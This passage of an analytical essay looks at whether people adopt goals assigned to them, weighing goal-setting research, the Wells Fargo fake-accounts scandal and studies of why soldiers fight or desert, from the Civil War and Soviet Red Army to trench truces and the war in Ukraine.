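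Some of the later research is weaker than the 2004 experiment. Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers* describes a study in which a series of high goals led to mental depletion and unethical behaviour. Depletion here means that self-control runs down with use, but when 23 laboratories tested that idea together in 2016, they found almost no effect. People may still cheat more after several hard targets, but probably for some other reason.

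Research on dishonesty has also had serious data problems. Max Bazerman, who wrote *Goals Gone Wild* with three colleagues, also co-wrote a well-known 2012 paper claiming that people report more honestly if they sign a form at the top. The journal retracted it in 2021 after other researchers showed that someone had fabricated data in one of its experiments. That paper was not about goals, and Bazerman was not an author of the 2004 experiment, so the retraction is only a reason to want replications.

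The latest criticism concerns Latham's own research. He came to believe that employers could raise performance without stating a goal, by showing employees a picture of a runner winning a race. If this worked, it would matter for the goal-slot claim, because a principal could give people a goal without their considering or accepting it. According to Replication Index's *Gary Latham* (2026), studies of this kind by Latham and his collaborators succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 24% for studies by everyone else. In four later experiments that Latham co-authored, participants who saw such a picture but got no feedback on their performance did better by only 0.13 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Latham says that he has no unpublished failures and that his studies probably worked because he ran pilot studies first. The criticism doesn't affect the evidence on goals that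 people know they have, for which acceptance still seems to matter.

### Wells Fargo

The best-documented recent case of cheating under assigned targets comes from Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks. Its managers believed that customers with several of its products were more profitable and more loyal, so they aimed to sell eight to each household. Branch employees had quotas for new accounts. The bank wanted a deeper relationship with each customer, and it measured this by the number of products sold.

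In September 2016 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined the bank $100 million. According to its order, employees had opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for about 565,000 credit cards that customers may not have authorised. The bank later raised its estimate to as many as 3.5 million accounts over a longer period. Employees briefly moved customers' money into new accounts so that the accounts would count towards their sales. They also made up email addresses to enrol people in online banking.

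The bank admitted further details in 2020, when it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle investigations by the Justice Department and another federal agency. Some employees had replaced customers' phone numbers and addresses with false ones. This kept customers from finding out about the accounts and kept the bank from reaching them for its customer-satisfaction surveys. The employees needed a fairly good understanding of the bank to work out how this check operated and disable it.

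None of this helped the bank. The 1.5 million deposit accounts produced only about $2 million in fees, while the bank's penalties in 2016 alone came to $185 million. An employee who wanted Wells Fargo to have loyal and profitable customers would have had good reason not to open an account the customer didn't want.

Between 2011 and 2016, the bank referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation over their sales practices and dismissed more than 5,300. Many others lost their jobs, or feared losing them, for selling too little. In 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, charged former executives and alleged that managers checked employees' sales daily or hourly and threatened to dismiss people who fell short. In a 2017 report, the bank's independent directors said employees who had cheated blamed this pressure most often and the bonuses less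 often. Employees explaining their own misconduct have an obvious reason to blame their managers, but fear of dismissal is a plausible motive for people who depend on their wages.

Other employees refused. Some sued the bank in 2016, saying it had demoted or dismissed them for missing quotas that they could have met only by cheating. Others reported their colleagues. In 2017 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration ordered the bank to reinstate a former branch manager from Pomona, California, who said it had dismissed her in 2011 after she complained about colleagues opening accounts without customers' consent. Reporting a colleague is risky, and she gained nothing obvious from it. She may have cared about the customers, the law or the bank's reputation. Any of these would explain why she complained while other employees with the same target invented accounts.

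Refusals also changed who stayed. If a branch loses the people who won't cheat, because they miss their quotas or can't bear the job, the remaining staff will seem easier to direct than people in general, as the Vermont students did without the refusers.

### Adopted targets or fear

A defender of replacement could accept all of this and say that we have misidentified the goal. Perhaps the Wells Fargo employee came to want a higher number of accounts above everything else, as the bank had told her to. She would then cheat with a clear conscience, because a false account raises the number as much as a real one. On this view, gaming shows that people adopt assigned goals too literally.

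Most of the records fit the idea that people adopted the measure as a goal about as well as they fit self-interest. Teachers altered the scores that counted, and training centres stopped helping people on the day the measure stopped. People with either motive would do this. They would also hide the evidence, since the bank would delete any false account it discovered and the account would no longer count toward the target.

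The evidence from the training centres rules out one version of the idea, in which a manager's outermost goal was a high employment rate. Such a manager would not deliberately lower this year's rate whenever the award was already safe or out of reach. A defender of the idea would have to say that she had adopted the goal of beating the target in as many years as possible. But the budget award paid for exactly that, so the defender would need some reason to think she had adopted this goal rather than just wanted the award.

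The 2004 experiment is more useful because 44 of the students had a target but no reward for reaching it, and nobody could fire them. Ten of them still overstated their performance. Schweitzer told Penn Today that merely having a goal gives people a "psychic benefit" that is motivating in itself. The later paper *Motivated to disengage* likewise argues that a wish for rewards doesn't fully explain cheating, and emphasises people's commitment to the goal. This is a fair objection to the simple explanation that people cheat for money, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers in 2004 tested only for a difference in the direction they expected. By the stricter test that most psychologists use, the gap between these students and those told to do their best could be due to chance.

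Even if the gap is real, a student who had adopted the goal of making nine words would not achieve it by ticking a box. Ticking it would help only if she wanted to feel or appear successful, and she probably wanted that before anyone mentioned nine words. The students' answers about commitment also support this. Those who reported more commitment to the goal made more valid words, but those who overstated reported no more commitment than those who didn't. Only 26 students overstated, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

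A researcher could study bank employees who had already given notice to see whether they had been cheating because they had adopted the target or because they feared dismissal. They would have the same quota and the same ability to invent accounts, but no job to protect. If they had adopted the number of accounts as their outermost goal, they should keep cheating until their last day, perhaps more than before, since dismissal would no longer deter them. If they had cheated out of fear, they should stop. Those who cheated for a bonus should stop once they could no longer collect it.

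A researcher could also check whether employees kept inventing accounts after reaching the quota. An employee acting out of fear has a reason to stop there, while one who wants as many accounts as possible does not. A bonus for each extra account would give both a reason to continue, so the comparison would work best among employees whose pay didn't rise beyond the quota.

Wells Fargo abolished its product sales goals in October 2016, and customers opened 44% fewer checking accounts that month than a year earlier. If employees had adopted the number of accounts as their own goal, they should have kept pursuing it after the bank stopped asking. This is only a rough test, because the scandal had been in the news for weeks and many potential customers had presumably gone to another bank.

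## Surveys, interviews and archives on why soldiers fight

The threat of losing her job may explain why a bank employee tries to meet her quota, but a soldier may die carrying out his orders. This makes armies the hardest case for the instrumental explanation. Pay and promotion are worth little to someone who expects to be killed, yet millions of people have advanced towards machine guns because an officer told them to. If assigned goals ever replace people's outermost goals, we might expect to see it in war.

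Researchers have mostly explained soldiers' behaviour by loyalty to their comrades, fear of what their own side will do if they run, or belief in the cause. Loyalty to comrades is a form of identification, though with a few dozen people rather than the army. Fear is an instrumental motive, since the soldier fights to avoid punishment. A soldier who already believed in the cause when he enlisted has received orders he agrees with.

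### Loyalty to the small unit

During the Second World War, the sociologist Samuel Stouffer ran large surveys for the United States Army, in which he asked combat veterans what had mattered most in making them want to keep going. Among enlisted men, the most common answer was getting the task finished (39%), followed by solidarity with the group (14%). Many men wanted the war over so that they could go home. A soldier who takes a hill for that reason is treating its capture as a means of getting home, even if he fights bravely.

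Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz tried to explain why the German army kept fighting in 1944 and 1945, when it had almost certainly lost. In a 1948 article based largely on interviews with prisoners, they argued that an ordinary soldier fought as long as his squad held together and gave him affection and respect. Leaflets attacking Nazi ideology had little effect on such men. But Shils and Janowitz also thought that 10% to 15% of enlisted men were committed Nazis who helped hold units together, so ideology had an indirect role even in their account.

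Their evidence probably understates that role. Prisoners had good reason to hide Nazi beliefs from the Allies, and the most fanatical soldiers may have been less likely to surrender.

The historian Omer Bartov objected that German units on the Eastern Front lost men so fast that few small groups lasted long enough to explain why soldiers kept fighting. His book *Hitler's Army* (1991) attributes their persistence to years of Nazi indoctrination and to savage discipline, under which the army executed roughly 15,000 of its own soldiers. But executions on that scale might have kept even men without Nazi beliefs in line, so it is hard to tell how much the indoctrination added. Strangers under fire may also form close ties within days.

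### Desertion in the Union Army

Records of soldiers' actions avoid some of these problems. *Cowards and Heroes* (Costa and Kahn, 2001) followed 31,854 white enlisted men in 303 Union infantry companies during the American Civil War. Pay was low and often late. A deserter had about a 40% chance of being caught, and the army executed 147 of roughly 200,000 deserters. A man who cared only about his own safety and income should have gone home, but more than 90% of the men stayed.

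A company had about 100 men, usually from the same area. Costa and Kahn estimated how each feature of a man or his company changed his risk of deserting at any given time, allowing for men who died or left the company before they could desert. An increase of one standard deviation in the mix of occupations in a company raised the risk by about 25%. Companies with more varied birthplaces had more arrests and absences without leave, but their higher desertion rate could have been due to chance.

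This may be because people fight for others like themselves, but it could also be because they fear gossip. Soldiers wrote home about who had behaved badly, so a man whose neighbours served beside him could not desert without people at home hearing about it. Men who had enlisted in larger towns deserted more, perhaps because they could return without everyone knowing what they had done. Either way, other people's opinions seem to have mattered more to many soldiers than the army's punishments.

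Belief in the cause also reduced desertion. Volunteers had about a 25% lower risk of deserting than draftees and paid substitutes, and the risk was about 10% lower for men from counties where Lincoln's share of the 1860 vote was 20 points higher.

Other results show what else the men wanted. Married men had a 38% higher risk of deserting than single men, and desertion fell when the Union was winning. A soldier who wanted to live and to see his family, as well as to win, might well decide that a losing war was no longer worth the danger. If he had wanted only victory, he would have had no reason to leave after a defeat, when the army needed him most.

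Nobody assigned these men to companies at random, so mixed companies may have differed in other ways. Loyalty to neighbours can also work against an army. Costa and Kahn note that the sociologist Peter Bearman found more desertion in Confederate companies from North Carolina when their men came from the same place. Such men could decide together that their county needed them more than the Confederacy did, so a close group will carry out an assigned goal reliably only while its members think they should.

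### Friendship and shared tasks

In 2003 Leonard Wong and three co-authors asked Stouffer's question of American soldiers who had just fought in Iraq. The most common answer was that they fought for their buddies. *Why They Fight*, the researchers' report for the US Army War College, concluded that social cohesion, meaning the emotional bonds between soldiers, was still a central motive. Many soldiers also spoke of bringing freedom to Iraq, more than the researchers had expected based on earlier wars.

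Robert MacCoun, Elizabeth Kier and Aaron Belkin disputed this in 2006. They distinguished social cohesion from task cohesion, a group's shared commitment to a goal that its members have to reach together. People can work well with colleagues they dislike, and good friends can agree to avoid a dangerous job. Earlier research, including a 1994 review by Brian Mullen and Carolyn Copper, had found that commitment to the task predicted a group's performance much better than how much its members liked each other. The review also found that success seemed to produce cohesion more than the reverse.

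MacCoun and colleagues also criticised the interviews. Wong's team had talked only to survivors from units that had fought and won, with no comparable group that had fought badly. If soldiers in a failing unit loved their friends just as much, friendship would not explain why the other units succeeded.

These criticisms are strong, but they don't show that the soldiers were wrong about their own motives. Friendship may explain why a man stays at the front, even though shared commitment to the task explains how well his unit fights. The soldiers in Iraq also described their bonds partly as trust that someone would protect them, which is hard to classify as either friendship or commitment to a task.

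Task cohesion is closer than friendship to adopting an assigned goal, because the group's members all want to take the hill. But they may want to take it because failure would get them killed, and they can switch to another hill the next day, much as the delivery manager can switch to packaging costs.

Wong's team also interviewed Iraqi prisoners, who said little about loyalty to their units and a lot about fear of punishment by the regime. Their account may be true, given how quickly many Iraqi units collapsed, but it was also the safest one for prisoners to give Americans.

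### Letters, votes and radio

In *For Cause and Comrades* (1997), the historian James McPherson looked for motives in the letters and diaries that 1,076 soldiers wrote during the Civil War. McPherson found plenty of loyalty to comrades, but also far more talk of duty, honour and the cause than Stouffer's results would suggest. Censors did not read the letters, so the men could write freely.

But the soldiers were writing to people whose respect they wanted, and men who could not write left no letters. Costa and Kahn found that illiterate soldiers had about a 60% higher risk of deserting than literate ones, so a collection of letters over-represents the men who stayed.

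Soldiers may also come to believe in a cause while serving it. In 1864 Lincoln won 78% of the soldiers' vote and 53% of the civilian vote, although 40% to 45% of soldiers came from families that had been Democratic in 1860. Some of these men had probably changed their minds in the army. If so, military service can change fairly high-level goals, as Akerlof and Kranton think West Point does, but the change took years of danger alongside other believers. The vote exaggerates the change if disillusioned men had already gone home.

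Whether soldiers mention ideology depends a lot on how they came to be in the army. When the psychologist John Dollard surveyed Americans who had fought in the Spanish Civil War, they named ideology as the most important help in overcoming fear. It came far down the list for Stouffer's soldiers. Like Benito, the men in Spain had chosen whom to serve, and they had crossed an ocean to fight for a cause, while most American soldiers in the Second World War were conscripts.

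To get round this problem, a researcher needs something that changes people's beliefs without changing who joins. In *Propaganda and Combat Motivation*, Barber and Miller (2019) used Nazi radio broadcasts. Reception in each district depended partly on transmitter positions and terrain, which have little to do with the courage of local men. Soldiers from districts with greater potential exposure to the broadcasts were more likely to win medals for valour, even after adjustment for their backgrounds and likely exposure to combat.

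Compared with prisoners' statements, this is better evidence that indoctrination can make people fight harder. But it doesn't show exactly what the broadcasts changed. Listeners may have come to hate the enemy or learned what their country would admire. Officers may also have been more willing to decorate men who sounded like good Nazis.

Admiration can make people risk their lives. In *Killer Incentives* (2022), Philipp Ager, Leonardo Bursztyn and Hans-Joachim Voth studied German fighter pilots. When the armed forces praised a pilot in their daily bulletin, men who had once flown with him began to take more risks. The best of them shot down more planes, while average pilots shot down only slightly more and died considerably more often. Their orders had not changed, so the likeliest explanation is that they wanted to keep up with someone they knew. Byrnes's account of approval predicts this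 kind of behaviour, but average pilots who died for very few extra victories weren't making full use of their judgement.

### Stalin's terror and the Red Army

A state can impose fear more easily than belief. In the 1930s, the Soviet secret police arrested huge numbers of people to meet regional quotas, often with little regard for what any individual had done. A few years later, the Soviet state needed those people's neighbours to fight for it. Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov (2022), in *Fighting for Tyranny*, studied how the arrests affected those soldiers.

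They expected two opposing effects, and described them in a simple model. Suppose a soldier would choose an effort of *m* if there had been no repression. Repression of strength *r* makes him less willing to fight for the state, so the effort he now prefers is *m − α·r*. It also leads him to expect punishment if he does less than his officers order, which is an effort of *o*. He chooses the effort *a* that makes this as small as possible:

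*(a − (m − α·r))² + δ·r·(o − a)²*

The first term is his dislike of doing more or less than he wants to. The second is the punishment he expects, and it applies only if *a* is below *o*. A soldier who would fall short therefore chooses

*a = (m − α·r + δ·r·o)/(1 + δ·r)*

while one who still wants to do more than his orders require simply chooses *m − α·r*. For example, let the ordered effort be 10, and let *r*, *α* and *δ* all be 1.

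| Soldier | Effort without repression | Effort with repression |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 4 | 6.5 |
| Willing to do what he is told | 10 | 9.5 |
| Eager | 14 | 13 |

Fear brings a reluctant soldier closer to doing what he is ordered to do. An eager soldier would have followed orders anyway, so fear doesn't change his obedience, but it makes him care less about the state he is fighting for.

To test this, Rozenas and colleagues linked Red Army personnel records for more than 11 million soldiers to over two million pre-war arrests. They counted the arrests within 10 kilometres of each soldier's birthplace and compared soldiers born in the same 25-by-25-kilometre square. They treated death or injury in battle as a sign that a man had obeyed orders, and medals for valour as a sign of initiative. They counted men as having fled if they went missing, surrendered, deserted, changed sides or were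 punished for misconduct. The army gave no material rewards for fighting well, so such rewards can't explain the differences in soldiers' behaviour.

The table compares soldiers from places with 32 arrests and soldiers from places with none.

| Outcome | Average for all soldiers | Difference, in percentage points | Difference within the same unit and month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed or wounded | 21.4% | +1.8 | +0.7 |
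| Flight | 25.6% | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Medal for valour | 17.9% | −0.7 | −0.1 |

In the first comparison, soldiers from places with more arrests were more likely to be casualties and less likely to flee or win medals, which fits the model. A second method, which used sudden changes in the number of arrests across regional borders, gave larger differences in the same directions.

The result for flight is hard to interpret because it comes mostly from men the army listed as missing. Most of them had become prisoners, but Soviet officers avoided reporting surrenders because they might be blamed for them. Whole units sometimes surrendered together, so a missing man had not necessarily stopped trying. Recorded desertion and treason were very slightly higher among soldiers from heavily repressed places in the main comparison, but this difference was not robust to further checks.

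Some evidence suggests that fear influenced these soldiers. An order in August 1941 allowed the state to arrest the families of men who surrendered, and another in July 1942 created units to detain or shoot soldiers who retreated. After each order, the difference in rates of flight grew between units with more men from repressed places and units with fewer. But soldiers were also learning how badly the Germans treated prisoners, which gave all of them a reason not to surrender.

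Repression led other men to desert. *What Are We Fighting for?* (2014), a study of Soviet loyalty during the war, describes soldiers who deserted in Ukraine in 1941 because, they said, the Bolsheviks had "sucked our blood for twenty-five years".

The medal result bears most directly on whether someone can force a person to pursue a goal with all of his ability, but it is the least certain of the three results. Among soldiers serving in the same unit in the same month, the difference almost disappears and could easily be due to chance, so some of the original gap may reflect where and when men served. The Red Army gave 90% of its valour medals for actions after the summer of 1943, which men who had already died could not win. However, an analysis of whole units found that those with more men from repressed places won fewer medals late in the war.

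Prejudice doesn't seem to explain the gap. Officers probably didn't know how many people the police had arrested near a soldier's birthplace, and men from heavily repressed places were no less likely to be promoted.

### Secret police behind the lines

Lyall and Zhukov (2025), in *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War*, looked at threats during the war itself. They counted the secret police officers attached to each of 1,048 Soviet divisions, month by month. These officers could punish deserters without a trial, and commanded the companies that blocked retreats. In divisions with twice as many of these officers, the share of monthly losses listed as missing was 1.4 percentage points lower, and the share listed as killed was 0.5 points higher. Desertions fell slightly, and the share of soldiers with valour medals was 0.3 points lower.

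For an average division, this means about two fewer men going missing and three more dying each month. The police tended to send more officers to divisions where they expected men to flee, so the true effect on flight may be larger.

Lyall and Zhukov suggest that even eager soldiers might do less under such a system, because if the police can punish any departure from normal conduct, doing more than orders require is also risky. A frightened soldier may therefore work to rule for safety, whereas employees do it to put pressure on an employer.

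They also compared two similar divisions that fought side by side near Leningrad in 1941. The 168th had 57 secret police officers and the 90th had one. In October, soldiers taken prisoner made up 4% of the 168th's recorded losses and 20% of the 90th's. The 168th attacked repeatedly, while the 90th recorded only one counterattack in about six weeks.

The details make the statistics harder to interpret. The commander of the 168th ordered attacks without first shelling the enemy, even when he had the guns to do it. His tactics were part of the reason more of his men died, so their deaths are a poor measure of their effort. The 90th won more medals, but the difference is only 19 decorated men against eight, and many of its soldiers had fought hard to escape encirclement. These soldiers may have planned well and shown great courage, but they were trying to save themselves.

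The pattern extends beyond the Soviet Union. Across 526 land battles between 1939 and 2011, armies that used blocking units had fewer men missing but more killed and wounded, and lost more men relative to the enemy's losses. They won 28% of their wars, compared with 37% for other armies. Desperate armies may be more likely to use such units, so these figures don't prove that the units caused defeats. But they give no sign that fear makes soldiers fight as well as they can.

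### Quiet sectors and silent rifles

Soldiers who don't run away may still avoid fighting. According to 1914-1918-online's *Between Acceptance and Refusal*, desertion from the German army in the First World War remained insignificant until defeat became obvious in 1918. But on some parts of the Western Front, the men who stayed in the trenches tried not to hurt the enemy, and the enemy did the same.

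The sociologist Tony Ashworth described these tacit truces in *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980), using diaries, memoirs, official records and interviews with British veterans. He estimated that the truces occurred in about a third of British divisions' tours in the trenches. Neither side shelled the other's ration parties, and patrols that met at night pretended not to notice each other. When commanders demanded more shooting, gunners fired at the same spot at the same time each day so the enemy knew when to keep clear.

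The soldiers gamed their orders, using skill and patience to defeat the purpose of those orders while appearing to carry them out. A general could count the shells his guns fired, but he couldn't easily see whether the gunners were trying to hit anyone. The truces are good evidence for the planning claim because the soldiers coordinated them with an enemy they could not safely talk to.

The truces are strong evidence against the idea that the army's goals replaced the soldiers' own. Ashworth found that elite battalions were less inclined to keep truces, so some soldiers shared more of the army's aims. But the same men could keep a sector quiet for weeks and then fight fiercely in a major battle. High command eventually undermined many truces by ordering raids on enemy trenches. Raids were much harder to fake because commanders expected prisoners or other proof, and each raid gave the other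 side a reason to retaliate.

Ashworth's estimate can only be rough, because men who had made a truce had good reason to keep it out of official reports. His sample of veterans also probably overrepresents quiet sectors, where soldiers were more likely to survive.

In *Men Against Fire* (1947), the American army historian S. L. A. Marshall made a better-known claim about military shirking, that no more than about 15% to 25% of riflemen fired at the enemy in a typical action in the Second World War. He said he learned this by interviewing infantry companies as groups soon after they fought. If he was right, most riflemen accepted the danger of battle but would not do the main job the army had given them.

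The figure doesn't deserve much trust. The historian Roger Spiller investigated it in 1988 and found no sign in Marshall's surviving notebooks that he had collected statistics on who fired. An officer who accompanied Marshall to many interviews didn't remember him asking about it. Marshall also gave inconsistent accounts of how many companies he had interviewed. Later, Robert Engen examined questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers had filled in during the war and found few complaints about men failing to fire. Some officers thought their men fired too much.

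Even an accurate count would not explain why a soldier did not fire. He may have been unwilling to kill, but he may also have had no target, been saving ammunition or not wanted to give away his position. The truces Ashworth studied are better evidence of shirking because the sources describe what the men were trying to do.

### The war in Ukraine

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, soldiers have fought for money, under coercion and out of belief. Russia has recruited many soldiers by paying them to sign up. In July 2024, for example, Moscow's city government raised its signing bonus to 1.9 million roubles, about $22,000, and said a recruit could earn up to 5.2 million roubles in his first year. The state also promises large payments to the families of soldiers who die. The instrumental explanation can therefore account for some people who expect to be killed, provided they care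 about their families.

But a signing bonus gives a soldier no reason to attack once he has it, and since September 2022 most Russian soldiers have been unable to leave when their contracts expire. This helps explain why an army that pays so well might also threaten its own men. One soldier told a reporter, "If we go back, they'll shoot us." Lyall and Zhukov list press and intelligence reports of Russian forces firing on soldiers who tried to surrender, holding men in open pits and placing troops behind the front to stop retreats.

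He was a prisoner of the Ukrainians, so he had a reason to say that he had fought against his will. Similar accounts from soldiers who were still serving make his account of the threats more credible, but they don't show how many men would have run if nobody had threatened them. The Soviet studies could compare millions of records because the archives opened decades after the war, but nobody outside Russia has comparable records for the war in Ukraine.

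Ukraine had the opposite problem at first, with more volunteers in early 2022 than it could easily equip. Since then it has relied increasingly on conscription, and soldiers have served for years with no fixed date of release. In November 2024, the Associated Press reported that prosecutors had charged more than 100,000 soldiers under the country's desertion laws since the invasion began.

The soldiers counted in this figure may still have cared whether Ukraine won. Some had fought for more than two years before they left, and in August 2024 parliament made it easier for first-time offenders to return to their units without punishment. A man can want his country to survive and also want to sleep, see his children and stay alive. After two years at the front, he may still want all of these things but rank them differently than when he volunteered.
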